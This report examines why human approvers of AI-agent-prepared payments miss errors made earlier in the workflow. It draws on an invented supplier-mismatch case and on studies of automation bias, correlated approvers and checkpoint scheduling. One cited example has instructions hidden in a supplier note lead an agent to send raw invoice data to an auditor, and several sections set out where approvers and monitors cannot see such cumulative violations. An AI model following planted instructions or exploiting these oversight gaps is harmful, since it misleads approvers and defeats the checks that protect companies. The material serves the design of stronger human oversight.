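# Human approval of AI-prepared transactions: why approvers miss errors made earlier in the workflow

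## How an AI-prepared transaction reaches a human approver

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. It can read email, search databases, fill in forms and write files. Companies now use agents to prepare payments, purchases, tax filings and data transfers. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* that 67% of finance teams already use some form of AI in accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' invoices.

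In many of these systems, the agent stops near the end of the process and asks a person before it does something with outside consequences. The screen or message in which it asks is an approval request. The approver is the person who allows or refuses the action, and an approval point is a place in the workflow where the agent must wait for that decision. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them asked the user to decide on actions as they came up, at least some of the time, and ChatGPT's chat mode did so for every action its permission settings covered.

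Whether an approver can catch a mistake depends heavily on where in the workflow it arose. A mistake in the last step tends to show in the approval request. An upstream error is a mistake in an earlier step that the agent carries forward into the action awaiting approval, and it may not show in the request at all.

### Six steps to one payment

In an invented example, a food manufacturer in England receives an emailed invoice from Tarnbeck Electrical Services Ltd for inspecting the wiring at one of its plants. The invoice is for £15,500 plus £3,100 in value added tax (VAT). The manufacturer's supplier list is a database with the name, address and bank account of every firm it pays. Years ago, a clerk entered the firm that sent the invoice as "Tarnbeck Elec Svcs". The list also includes Tarnbeck Electrical Systems Ltd, an unrelated business that maintains the plant's refrigeration controls.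 Neither record has a VAT number.

1. **Read the invoice.** The agent turns the PDF into text and gets every character right.
2. **Find the supplier record.** It searches the list for the VAT number on the invoice, finds nothing, and falls back on the name. "Tarnbeck Electrical Systems Ltd" looks more like the name on the invoice than "Tarnbeck Elec Svcs" does, so the agent picks it. This is the error.
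3. **Extract the amount and currency.** £18,600.00, in pounds sterling, which is correct.
4. **Match the purchase order**, the document by which the company agreed to the spending. The invoice carries no order number, so the agent searches the open orders filed under the record it has just picked. It finds a standing order for electrical maintenance with £40,000 unspent and reports a match.
5. **Assign account and tax codes.** The agent reuses the codes from earlier Tarnbeck Systems invoices: repairs and maintenance, standard-rate VAT. They happen to suit this invoice too.
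6. **Add the payment to a batch.** It copies the bank account from the supplier record and places the payment in Friday's run with 45 others.

The second step resembles how Payables Agent, part of Microsoft's Business Central accounting software, matches invoices to suppliers. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent first looks for an exact match on government registration numbers, then compares names and addresses, and can also run an AI search through the supplier list and past transactions. Microsoft warns that the matches can be inaccurate and tells users to review every draft. Payables Agent stops earlier than the invented agent, drafting purchase invoices that a person must approve before they enter the accounts.

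Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a process flow in which a supervisor steps in only if that agent cannot identify the supplier with confidence, so a confident wrong match does not bring in a supervisor. The strictest precaution in the flow applies to new suppliers. The agent creates the supplier's record in a blocked state so that staff can phone the supplier's finance department and confirm its bank details before anyone processes an invoice. Oracle's *Understanding Payee Control* describes a similar safeguard, which holds payments to a supplier whose bank details someone has changed until a second person approves the change. Both precautions make sense against fraud, but neither would stop the Tarnbeck payment, because the agent chose the wrong one of two genuine suppliers without creating or changing a record.

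Purchase-order matching seems more likely to catch the error, but it can also miss it. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that Microsoft's agent has since gained this feature, along with three-way matching, which compares the invoice with both the order and the record of goods received. In the invented case, the check passed because the agent looked only among the wrong supplier's orders. If the invoice had carried an order number, a match on that number would have led to an order under the other supplier and revealed the conflict. Three-way matching may not help either, because a standing order for services may have no delivery record to compare.

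### What the approver sees

The finance manager gets the approval request on Friday morning. The first two columns below list what the screen shows, and the other two list what the manager would need to know.

| Field | On the screen | Where the agent got it | Correct for this invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Tarnbeck Electrical Systems Ltd | Supplier record | No |
| Bank account | Ending 4471 | Supplier record | No |
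| Amount | £18,600.00 | Invoice | Yes |
| Invoice number | 2093 | Invoice | Yes |
| Purchase order | 7715, matched | Orders filed under the supplier record | No |
| Codes | Repairs, standard-rate VAT | Earlier invoices under the supplier record | Yes, by luck |

The payee, account and order on the screen all agree. The account belongs to the named payee, so a bank that compared the two would find a match, and the order was placed with that payee. But all three follow from the agent's choice of record in step two, so they would have agreed whichever record it picked. People are usually right to find agreement reassuring, but that is because separate sources seldom go wrong in the same way.

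The evidence that the payment is wrong is in the invoice, perhaps one click away. The invoice has "Services" where the screen has "Systems", and its bank account number ends in different digits. A manager who opens the invoice but compares only the amount will miss the error, though comparing the account numbers would reveal it in seconds.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) names this difference. A local violation is a breach of the user's instructions that is visible in the requested action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. A cumulative violation becomes visible only when someone relates the action to earlier steps. The paper's example also starts with supplier invoices. A user tells an agent to send the external auditor summary totals only. Midway, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to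 copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the action is forbidden because the file contains the raw rows. The paper is concerned with attackers and Tarnbeck involves only an honest mistake, but the approver's difficulty is the same. The manufacturer's standing instruction is to pay the firm that sent the invoice, and nobody can tell from the payment line alone which firm that was.

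Two kinds of record could help. A trace shows a person the agent's steps, tool calls and explanations. Microsoft provides one as a timeline of every step from the email's arrival to the finished draft, with the agent's reasons for its supplier match. Lineage is narrower and records which earlier data a file, figure or payment came from. For the Tarnbeck payment, it would link the account ending 4471 to the supplier record, and that record to a comparison of names in step two. A trace may well contain the same facts, scattered among many others. Hossain and colleagues object that a chronological log leaves the reviewer to work out which earlier steps are relevant to the current one.

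Approval prompts from coding agents have a similar gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but a person who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. A payment request does state its direct effect, the transfer of a given sum to a given account, but not why that account was chosen.

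### What an approval is for

When a finance manager presses "approve", the approval is meant to check for errors, give the consent of someone entitled to spend the company's money, and establish responsibility by recording a name and a time. In legal scholarship, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) draws similar distinctions for automated decisions in general, treating error correction, accountability, justification and the protection of dignity as separate roles for the person involved.

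A manager who clicks to approve a payment becomes responsible for it whatever they did beforehand, but they catch an error only if they looked at the right thing. Central Michigan University's guidance on internal control, the procedures by which an organisation guards against error and fraud, distinguishes approval from correct processing. It uses "validity" to mean that the appropriate person approved a transaction, and "accuracy" to mean that staff processed it correctly. Under these definitions, the Tarnbeck payment would be valid but inaccurate.

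The manager only partly consented to the payment. The manager agreed to send £18,600 to Tarnbeck Electrical Systems, and the money was sent as agreed, but the manager assumed that the company owed Tarnbeck the money and would have refused otherwise. The signature on the payment line records only the agreement to pay.

This matters when someone has to answer for a payment that went wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements are often beyond the person's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating the people involved. How far that excuses the finance manager depends on what the approval screen showed. If the invoice was attached, some of the blame seems fair. If the request showed only the payee, the account and the amount, the manager could not have found the error however carefully they read it, and logging them as the approver would mainly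 protect whoever designed the process from blame.

A company can also underestimate how much its agents do alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents by their autonomy and points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy says.

### Maker and checker

Finance departments had a form of this arrangement long before they used AI agents. Under maker-checker control, which banks also call dual approval or the four-eyes principle, one person enters a transaction and at least one other approves it. OpenStax's account of internal controls gives an older and simpler version, in which the person who writes a check should not also sign it. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be independent and competent, and names mistakes and internal fraud as the main targets.

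A second person helps prevent fraud merely by being there, because a dishonest clerk must find an accomplice or risk discovery. The checker's presence alone does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a clerk who has misread a supplier's name does not know there is anything to hide. An agent that has picked the wrong record is in much the same position. Catching these mistakes depends on how well the checker examines the transaction.

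*Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for business customers of the bank Citi, says that a checker can help spot typing errors in the account number or value of a transfer. This is plausible if the checker has the invoice to hand. The guide also promotes the convenience of verifying and releasing payments from a phone or tablet, where comparing documents is presumably harder. In the Tarnbeck case, the agent made no typing error; it copied the account number accurately, but from the wrong place. Adding checkers also doesn't guarantee that an error will be caught. In 2020, a mistaken Citibank payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon passed the bank's human checks.

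Agent approval copies this arrangement, with the agent as maker and the person as checker, but it leaves out the separate people whose records can be checked against each other. Syracuse University's *Internal Control Types and Activities* describes the ideal way for an office to handle incoming money: one person takes the cash and writes a receipt, a second prepares the bank deposit, and a third compares the deposit with the ledger each month. Because the third person compares records made by different people, a mistake by one colleague will probably show up as a mismatch. In the manufacturer's old accounts office, too, the clerk who looked up the supplier might have passed the invoice to a buyer who had met the electricians. The agent does all six steps itself, and it finds the purchase order, the codes and the bank account through the one supplier record it picked. The finance manager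 is independent of the agent, but everything on the manager's screen came through it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) raises the more extreme case of an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, which puts duties that companies spent decades separating under a single identity.

### Complacency, automation bias and review fatigue

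Suppose the invoice is attached and the finance manager still approves the incorrect transaction. Writers explain this with three terms, which they often use as if they meant the same thing.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some reasonable standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. For example, a manager who has seen the agent get hundreds of invoices right, and who has the month-end accounts to finish, might not open the next invoice. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects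 experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

Automation bias means following an automated system's output, or relying on its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person wrongly follows the system's recommendation. For example, the manager opens the invoice, sees "Services" where the screen has "Systems", and decides that the firm must have changed its name because the agent reported a match. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, the manager sees no warning and assumes there is nothing to find.

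Review fatigue, or approval fatigue, is the decline in careful checking as the number of requests grows. For example, a manager might compare account numbers for the first ten payments in a batch but have stopped by the fortieth. This can happen even if the manager has no particular trust in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep work moving, and doesn't necessarily mean that trust is growing.

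An omission error can look identical to a complacent one to an observer, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Fewer requests should help a tired approver but may do little for one who reads the invoice and then sides with the agent.

Approval rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, or even show that anything is wrong. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. That may be right, but an approver who never made a mistake would also approve 97% of requests if 3% of them deserved refusal. Interpreting an approval rate therefore requires knowing what share of requests contain an error, and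 hardly anyone knows that in ordinary work.

A change in the approval rate over time is a little more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing agent-written code, offers three explanations for a rising rate: reviewers may have learned that the agent deserves trust, be working through a backlog, or have stopped looking closely. Reviewers also left fewer comments as they approved more, which fits the last explanation best, though some of the reduction in effort could have been reasonable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests testing reviewers more directly by giving them materially wrong proposals, counting how many they catch, and blocking the actions before they can take effect.

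## Calculations: what a final check can catch and where checks should go

Approvers miss some errors through inattention, and only experiments can show how many. Other limits on what they can catch apply however carefully they read, and we can find those limits with simple logic and arithmetic.

### What the last action leaves out

Hossain and colleagues formally define local and cumulative violations using a monitor, a program that runs alongside the agent and keeps its own record. The monitor stores each step as an event with five parts: the operation, its actual arguments (such as a file name and a recipient), the resources it involved, its observed effects, and references to where the data came from. It takes these from the agent's calls and ignores the agent's own account of them. It builds up a state, S, from the events. This state includes a graph that connects files and other items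 with three types of link: "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to".

When the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies a lineage rule:

```
L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)
```

Here L(z) is the ancestry of an item z, and z′ is a new file that the agent wrote after reading z₁ to zₖ. Its ancestry includes the ancestors of every input, even an input from which the agent copied nothing. This overcounts ancestors, but it keeps raw invoice rows on the record however many intermediate files they pass through.

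Before the agent acts, the monitor computes the effect that the requested action, a, would have in state S and checks it against the user's policy, P. The verdict is "unknown" if the graph lacks a record required for the check, "violation" if the effect would breach the policy, and "allowed" otherwise. The monitor looks for missing records first, so it never returns "allowed" when a required record is missing.

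The monitor cannot determine whether an action is a violation from the data's origin alone. In the auditor example, the permitted summary totals also come from the raw invoice rows, because the agent added up those rows to produce them. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent produced the outgoing file from the rows.

Under these definitions, an approver who studies only the final action cannot detect a cumulative violation, however slowly they read it. Suppose that two runs end in the same request, to send report.csv to the auditor, but the file holds totals in one run and raw rows in the other. An approver who sees only the request sees the same screen both times, so any rule they follow must treat the two runs alike. They could approve both, refuse both, or refuse at random, but if they refuse 30% of the forbidden requests, they will also refuse 30% of the identical permitted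 ones. The same reasoning applies to the Tarnbeck payment line.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the history contributes by removing parts of it from their monitor. Of 80 scripted requests that contained a cumulative violation, the full monitor caught 69, the version without lineage links caught 48, and the version without any memory of earlier steps caught 16. The version without memory flagged only 3 of 120 harmless cases, so it did better than chance, which is better than the argument above would predict. This suggests that some of the requests contained a clue in their own arguments. The 80 requests were variants of 16 attack templates, so all these figures are rough.

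Keeping "unknown" separate from "allowed" can also block harmless work. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown case cut the share of harmless runs the agent could finish to 76.7%. A company with incomplete records that adopted the rule would soon be under pressure to relax it.

A monitor like this probably would not have stopped the Tarnbeck payment by itself. The payment's lineage would have been complete, so the verdict would not have been "unknown". To find a violation, the monitor would have had to decide whether the firm in the supplier record was the firm that sent the invoice, which is the question the agent got wrong. The finance manager could see from the lineage which comparison to repeat, but someone would still have to repeat it. The paper acknowledges this kind of limit. Its definitions describe what the verdicts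 should mean, but guarantee nothing where the policy is ambiguous or the monitor cannot see an effect.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that some violations cannot be detected even from a complete record of one run. For example, an agent might pay one supplier ahead of another because of something in a confidential file that it had permission to read only for a different purpose. Paying either supplier first is acceptable, but using the file to decide is a breach, and detecting it requires comparing runs in which the file had different contents. The paper proves that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot flag any run for this kind of breach. An approver who reads the entire trace before approving is in the same position as that monitor.

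### Six steps, a thousand payments

Many errors leave a sign that the approver can find. In an example with invented rates, an agent prepares 1,000 payments, each in six steps. It gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that all six steps are right is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%, so about 59 payments contain at least one error. An approver who catches 20% of the flawed payments stops 12 and lets 47 through.

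Multiplying the steps' success rates together gives only a baseline, because one step's errors can depend on another's (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). If each step is wrong in 10 payments per thousand, the number of flawed payments per thousand could range from 10, if the same payments go wrong at every step, to 60, if no payment goes wrong twice. The figure of 59, which assumes independent errors, is therefore almost the worst case. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the general point that multiplication understates the reliability of the whole chain when steps tend to succeed and fail together.

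That reassurance depends on every step being 99% right, and agents often get worse as a task goes on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the multiplication rule's predictions with the results of 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models. One model completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicted that it would complete 33.0% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper explains that agents tend to persist in a wrong call. Persisting in a mistake doesn't lower the success rate if the mistake has already made the task fail, but it would if agents recover from many of their mistakes on short tasks and from fewer on long ones. Average success across the ten models did not fall further between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%).

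In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that a curve based on multiplication fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The tasks were synthetic and some of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were already old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a current payments agent would fail. The timing of the errors may be more applicable. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last.

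### Adding a second approver

When approvers miss flawed payments, many companies respond by requiring a second signature. If the second approver also catches 20% of flawed payments, independently of the first, the number that get through falls from 47 to 37. It stays at 47 if the second approver misses exactly the same payments as the first.

Most pairs of approvers presumably fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of flawed payments that each approver misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

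```
m² + ρm(1 − m)
```

The first term is the overlap that two independent approvers would have by chance. The second is their covariance, the extra overlap that arises because they find the same payments difficult. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, generalize this to two checkers with different miss rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that with equal miss rates the result rises linearly from m² to m, where the second checker adds nothing.

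Rearranging the formula shows that the second approver catches a share equal to (1 − m)(1 − ρ) of the flawed payments that the first lets through. Correlation therefore reduces the second approver's catch rate from 1 − m by a fraction ρ. With a catch rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the second approver catches only 10% of these payments.

To choose a realistic correlation, we can borrow a convention that safety engineers use for a similar problem. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grades how much one human action depends on the one before it, in five levels from zero to complete. In the notation used here, its standard equations give the values of ρ below. The equations are conventions, and Yang and Park set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

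| Dependence | ρ | Share that both approvers miss | Flawed payments let through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 64% | 37 |
| Low | 0.05 | 65% | 38 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 66% | 39 |
| High | 0.5 | 72% | 42 |
| Complete | 1 | 80% | 47 |

All of these results are poor because each approver catches few flawed payments. Even if the two never caught the same payment, they would stop only 40% of the flawed ones and let 35 through. Dependence between approvers increases misses by a larger proportion when the approvers are good. Two independent approvers who each caught 80% would let through 2 flawed payments per thousand, but they would let through 7 if their results had a correlation of 0.5.

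Approvers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that half of the flawed payments show some sign of the error on the screen and half show none, and that each approver, working alone, notices 40% of the visible signs. Each then catches 20% of all flawed payments, as before. Together they miss 36% of the visible half and all of the hidden half. That leaves 40 flawed payments undetected, the same number the formula gives for a correlation of 0.25. A third approver would reduce the number to 36, but no number of approvers could reduce it below 29, because the remaining errors never appear on the screen. If each approver caught every error that showed on the screen, a second approver would find no additional errors.

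Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a decades-old software experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theory explained that some inputs are hard for everybody. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a person who repeats an AI system's check shares none of its software but can still make mistakes on the same hard cases.

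The effect can be extreme when checkers share their evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers that decided by majority. The panels failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks in ordinary conditions and on 99.6% when all three reviewers worked from the same faulty observation. Each reviewer alone was wrong more than 90% of the time with that fault, so voting could not help. Two managers who look at a screen filled in by the agent similarly share their evidence, though they can phone someone to check it.

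Choosing approvers who differ from each other helps, but their accuracy can matter more. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of AI models judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. The payment figures show a similar pattern. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, halving it would stop about two more payments per thousand, while raising both approvers' catch rates from 20% to 30% would stop seven more.

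The formula treats m as fixed. A manager who knows a colleague will also look may look less carefully, which would raise m for both of them. Only experiments can measure this effect.

### Deciding when to stop and ask

Another way to catch upstream errors is to check before the end of the workflow, and evidence on timing gives some support for this. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to annotate each run under a written protocol. The error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. According to the annotations, human review could have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs, but this was not tested, and the runs were question-answering and programming tasks rather than payments. The Tarnbeck error fits this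 pattern: it entered at the second of six steps, and the invoice that contradicted it was there from the start.

Checking every step would find errors early, but in the illustration it would take 6,000 checks to find about 60 errors. Manufacturers have faced the same trade-off on production lines, and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) traces the mathematics of placing inspections back to a 1964 paper by Lindsay and Bishop. *The Critical Horizon* studies a version of the problem in which the goal is to trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it. It finds that evenly spaced inspections are best if every step obscures the evidence equally.

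In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modeled the problem for AI agents, starting from how people deal with an agent's mistakes. They watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task, but saw the results of the other four only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end. One said that looking for an error in a long trace was a waste of time when the agent could have stopped earlier to clarify what was wanted.

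Most of the participants' work followed a cycle with four stages:

1. **Confirm.** The person checks whether the current result is what they expected.
2. **Diagnose.** If it isn't, they go through the steps from the beginning until they find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what it did wrong.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats that step and everything after it.

All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 reached the second and 33 reached the third. The most common agent error was an activity list that didn't match what the agent had done. In one case, the list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. An approver who trusted the list would have had no reason to object.

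The model finds the checking schedule that minimises the expected time for the whole cycle. Suppose that a person has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Write V(i) for the expected time to finish from step i under the best schedule, and T(i, j) for the expected time if the next check comes after j:

```
T(i, j) = time to confirm at j
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j)
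        + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of
              P(the first error is at m)
              × [ time to diagnose steps i+1 to m
                  + time to correct m
                  + time to redo steps m to j
                  + V(m−1) ]
```

V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible j. The second line covers the case where the check finds no error and the work continues from j. The rest covers the case where the check finds an error. The person then searches forward from the last verified step, the agent redoes the work, and the calculation resumes from m−1, the last step known to be right. Because each value depends mostly on later ones, the program starts at the final step, which always has a check, and works backwards.

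The paper's example has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If the first check comes after step two, there is a 49% chance that both steps are right, a 30% chance that the first is wrong, and a 21% chance that the first is right and the second wrong. Solving the recursion for every option shows that this is the best place for the first check. If the check finds nothing wrong, the agent should run to the end, where the person checks again. If it finds that step two was wrong, the next check should come after step three.

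This schedule takes about 7.5 units of expected time, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step and the time spent telling it what to correct. The less reliable steps come first, so a check straight after them prevents the agent from building three more steps on their errors. Once they are right, the later steps are reliable enough that another check would take more time than it saves.

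Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules on 48 people from a university. Each person supervised simulated agents at shopping, image editing and Overcooked, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with only the final check. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks.

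The time saved depended heavily on where the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors. People also spent 38% less time on each confirmation, since they had fewer steps to consider at once.

The experiment favored intermediate checks in one respect: six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. When errors are that common, stopping to check is usually worthwhile. The researchers had set the agents' accuracy at between 87.5% and 93% per step, which would make roughly two-thirds of complete runs go wrong, compared with 6% in the payment illustration. The results also cover only time and preference. They don't show whether intermediate checks made people notice errors they would otherwise have missed, which is what an approver of payments would most want to know.

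### Where the model does not fit payments

Zhou and colleagues varied the agent's success rate per step in a 16-step image-editing task. At 70% or below, the model's best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had only one check, at the end, which is the arrangement that failed in the Tarnbeck case.

Applying their image-editing times to the six-step payment shows why. Confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. A check after step three adds 10 seconds to every payment but saves an average of just over one second. It saves about 30 seconds of rework on the 3% of payments that go wrong in the first three steps, and a little searching on those that go wrong later.

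That reasoning is sound only if the final check catches everything. The model assumes that a person who looks at a wrong state always recognises it as wrong, but the formative study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent's choice was an error. The other three were games of Overcooked in which people saw that the result was odd but couldn't find the first mistake. An upstream error in a payment may be even harder to find, because the result might not look odd.

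The answer changes if checks are fallible. In the thousand-payment illustration, steps one and two introduce errors into about 20 payments, and a final approver who catches 20% lets 16 of those through. If someone spends ten seconds after step two comparing each invoice with the supplier record the agent chose, and catches half of these errors, the final approver lets through 8 of the remaining 10. The extra check takes a little under three hours per thousand payments and stops eight more errors, or about 21 minutes per error. That looks well worth it for payments the size of Tarnbeck's. In total, 39 flawed payments get through instead of 47, which is nearly as good as adding a fully independent second approver at the end.

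What a check shows matters as much as when it happens. A check after step two would show "Services" next to "Systems" right after the agent made its choice. A check after step four would also show a matching purchase order, which might reassure the person checking. The model places checks based on error rates and time. It could allow for longer confirmation times at some steps, but it can't represent an error being harder to see at one step than at another.

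The model also assumes that once a check passes, everything before it is right. In the illustration, about 10 of the 990 payments that pass the early check still contain an error from the first two steps, but the model would treat all 990 as correct up to that point. If a later check found something odd in one of those 10, the search for the cause would start at step three and could never reach the mistake. Similarly, a final approver who sees that a colleague has already verified the supplier might not check again.

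The model also measures everything in time, so a mistake counts only as the time it takes to redo the work. That is reasonable for image editing. A company that has paid the wrong firm can ask for the money back, but running the step again won't fix the mistake and may make it worse. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its outside effects, and that the restored agent may issue the same payment twice. In one benchmark they cite, agents that retried after losing an acknowledgement duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

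Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding money and risk to the cost of redoing a step, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting such a check where a person can still change the outcome. The paper warns that if an agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, a refusal may come after other actions have taken effect. A payments agent would therefore have to hold the transfer, and anything that depends on it, until the approver decides.

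## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation that is usually right

In the payment illustration, every approver had a fixed catch rate, such as 20%. A real approver's rate depends on what else they have to do, how often errors occur and who else is checking. Psychologists have measured these influences for more than thirty years, mostly by asking students to supervise simulated aircraft, factories and medical scans. Those tasks are very different from accounts payable, and some of the results apply to it better than others.

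### Steady automation and divided attention

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching automation failures. Their participants monitored an automated system while also doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were catching substantially fewer failures than those in the variable group.

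When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. So the people who missed failures while busy could probably still recognise one, but their attention was on their other tasks.

This fits the attention-based account in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. People with several things to do have to ration their attention, and it is sensible to give less to a system that has caused no trouble. This does no harm until the system fails. It suggests that a finance manager could catch more errors in half an hour set aside for approvals than in the same time spread between phone calls. That is an inference, since the participants watched a continuous process and a manager decides on one request at a time.

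Attention can also lapse while a person is looking directly at the error. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw its marks around the defects. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a participant uncovered and for how long.

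The robot's marks were complete for the first 240 images. In the last 80, they left out 5 of the 24 defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area, and rated their own effort and performance highly. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the people working with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence is weak, because the study had only 42 participants and the difference would not reach the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

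Some older work suggests that people can look at information without taking it in. In one study, people opened the information they needed to detect an automated aid's error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. In another, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation. If approvers behave the same way, a log showing that a manager had the Tarnbeck invoice open for eleven seconds is weak evidence that the manager compared it with anything.

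### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, which compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and was very reliable but not perfect. People without it outperformed people with it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and the half who had the aid had far lower response rates than those who relied on their instruments alone.

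The result shows that adding a good aid can lower people's performance on the same monitoring task, even though they can still read the instruments. It doesn't show that people are better off without automation in general, because an aid can save a great deal of work and prevent many errors that a tired person would make.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag (an error of omission) and to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted (an error of commission). Some participants also received training about automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

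That difference makes sense because a person making a commission error has contradictory evidence available, which training can teach them to take seriously, while nothing prompts a person making an omission error to remember the training.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling all such missed errors "over-reliance". They reviewed research on alerting systems, including a case study in health care, and argue that several mechanisms can cause people to miss an error. The term implies that people trust the machine too much and need retraining or a new procedure, which may leave other causes unaddressed. Excessive trust may not explain the errors missed in the circuit-board experiment, since participants still searched almost the whole board.

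### When someone else is also checking

People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. This matters for maker-checker control because the benefit of a second approver depends on both people maintaining their effort.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), another of Cymek's experiments, tested this with people who had to cross-check an automated process while doing other tasks. Some worked alone. Others shared the job with a partner and expected the researchers to assess only the team. They made significantly fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than the first group, and a pair's combined result was no better than that of one person working alone. A third group also worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs benefited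 from the second person.

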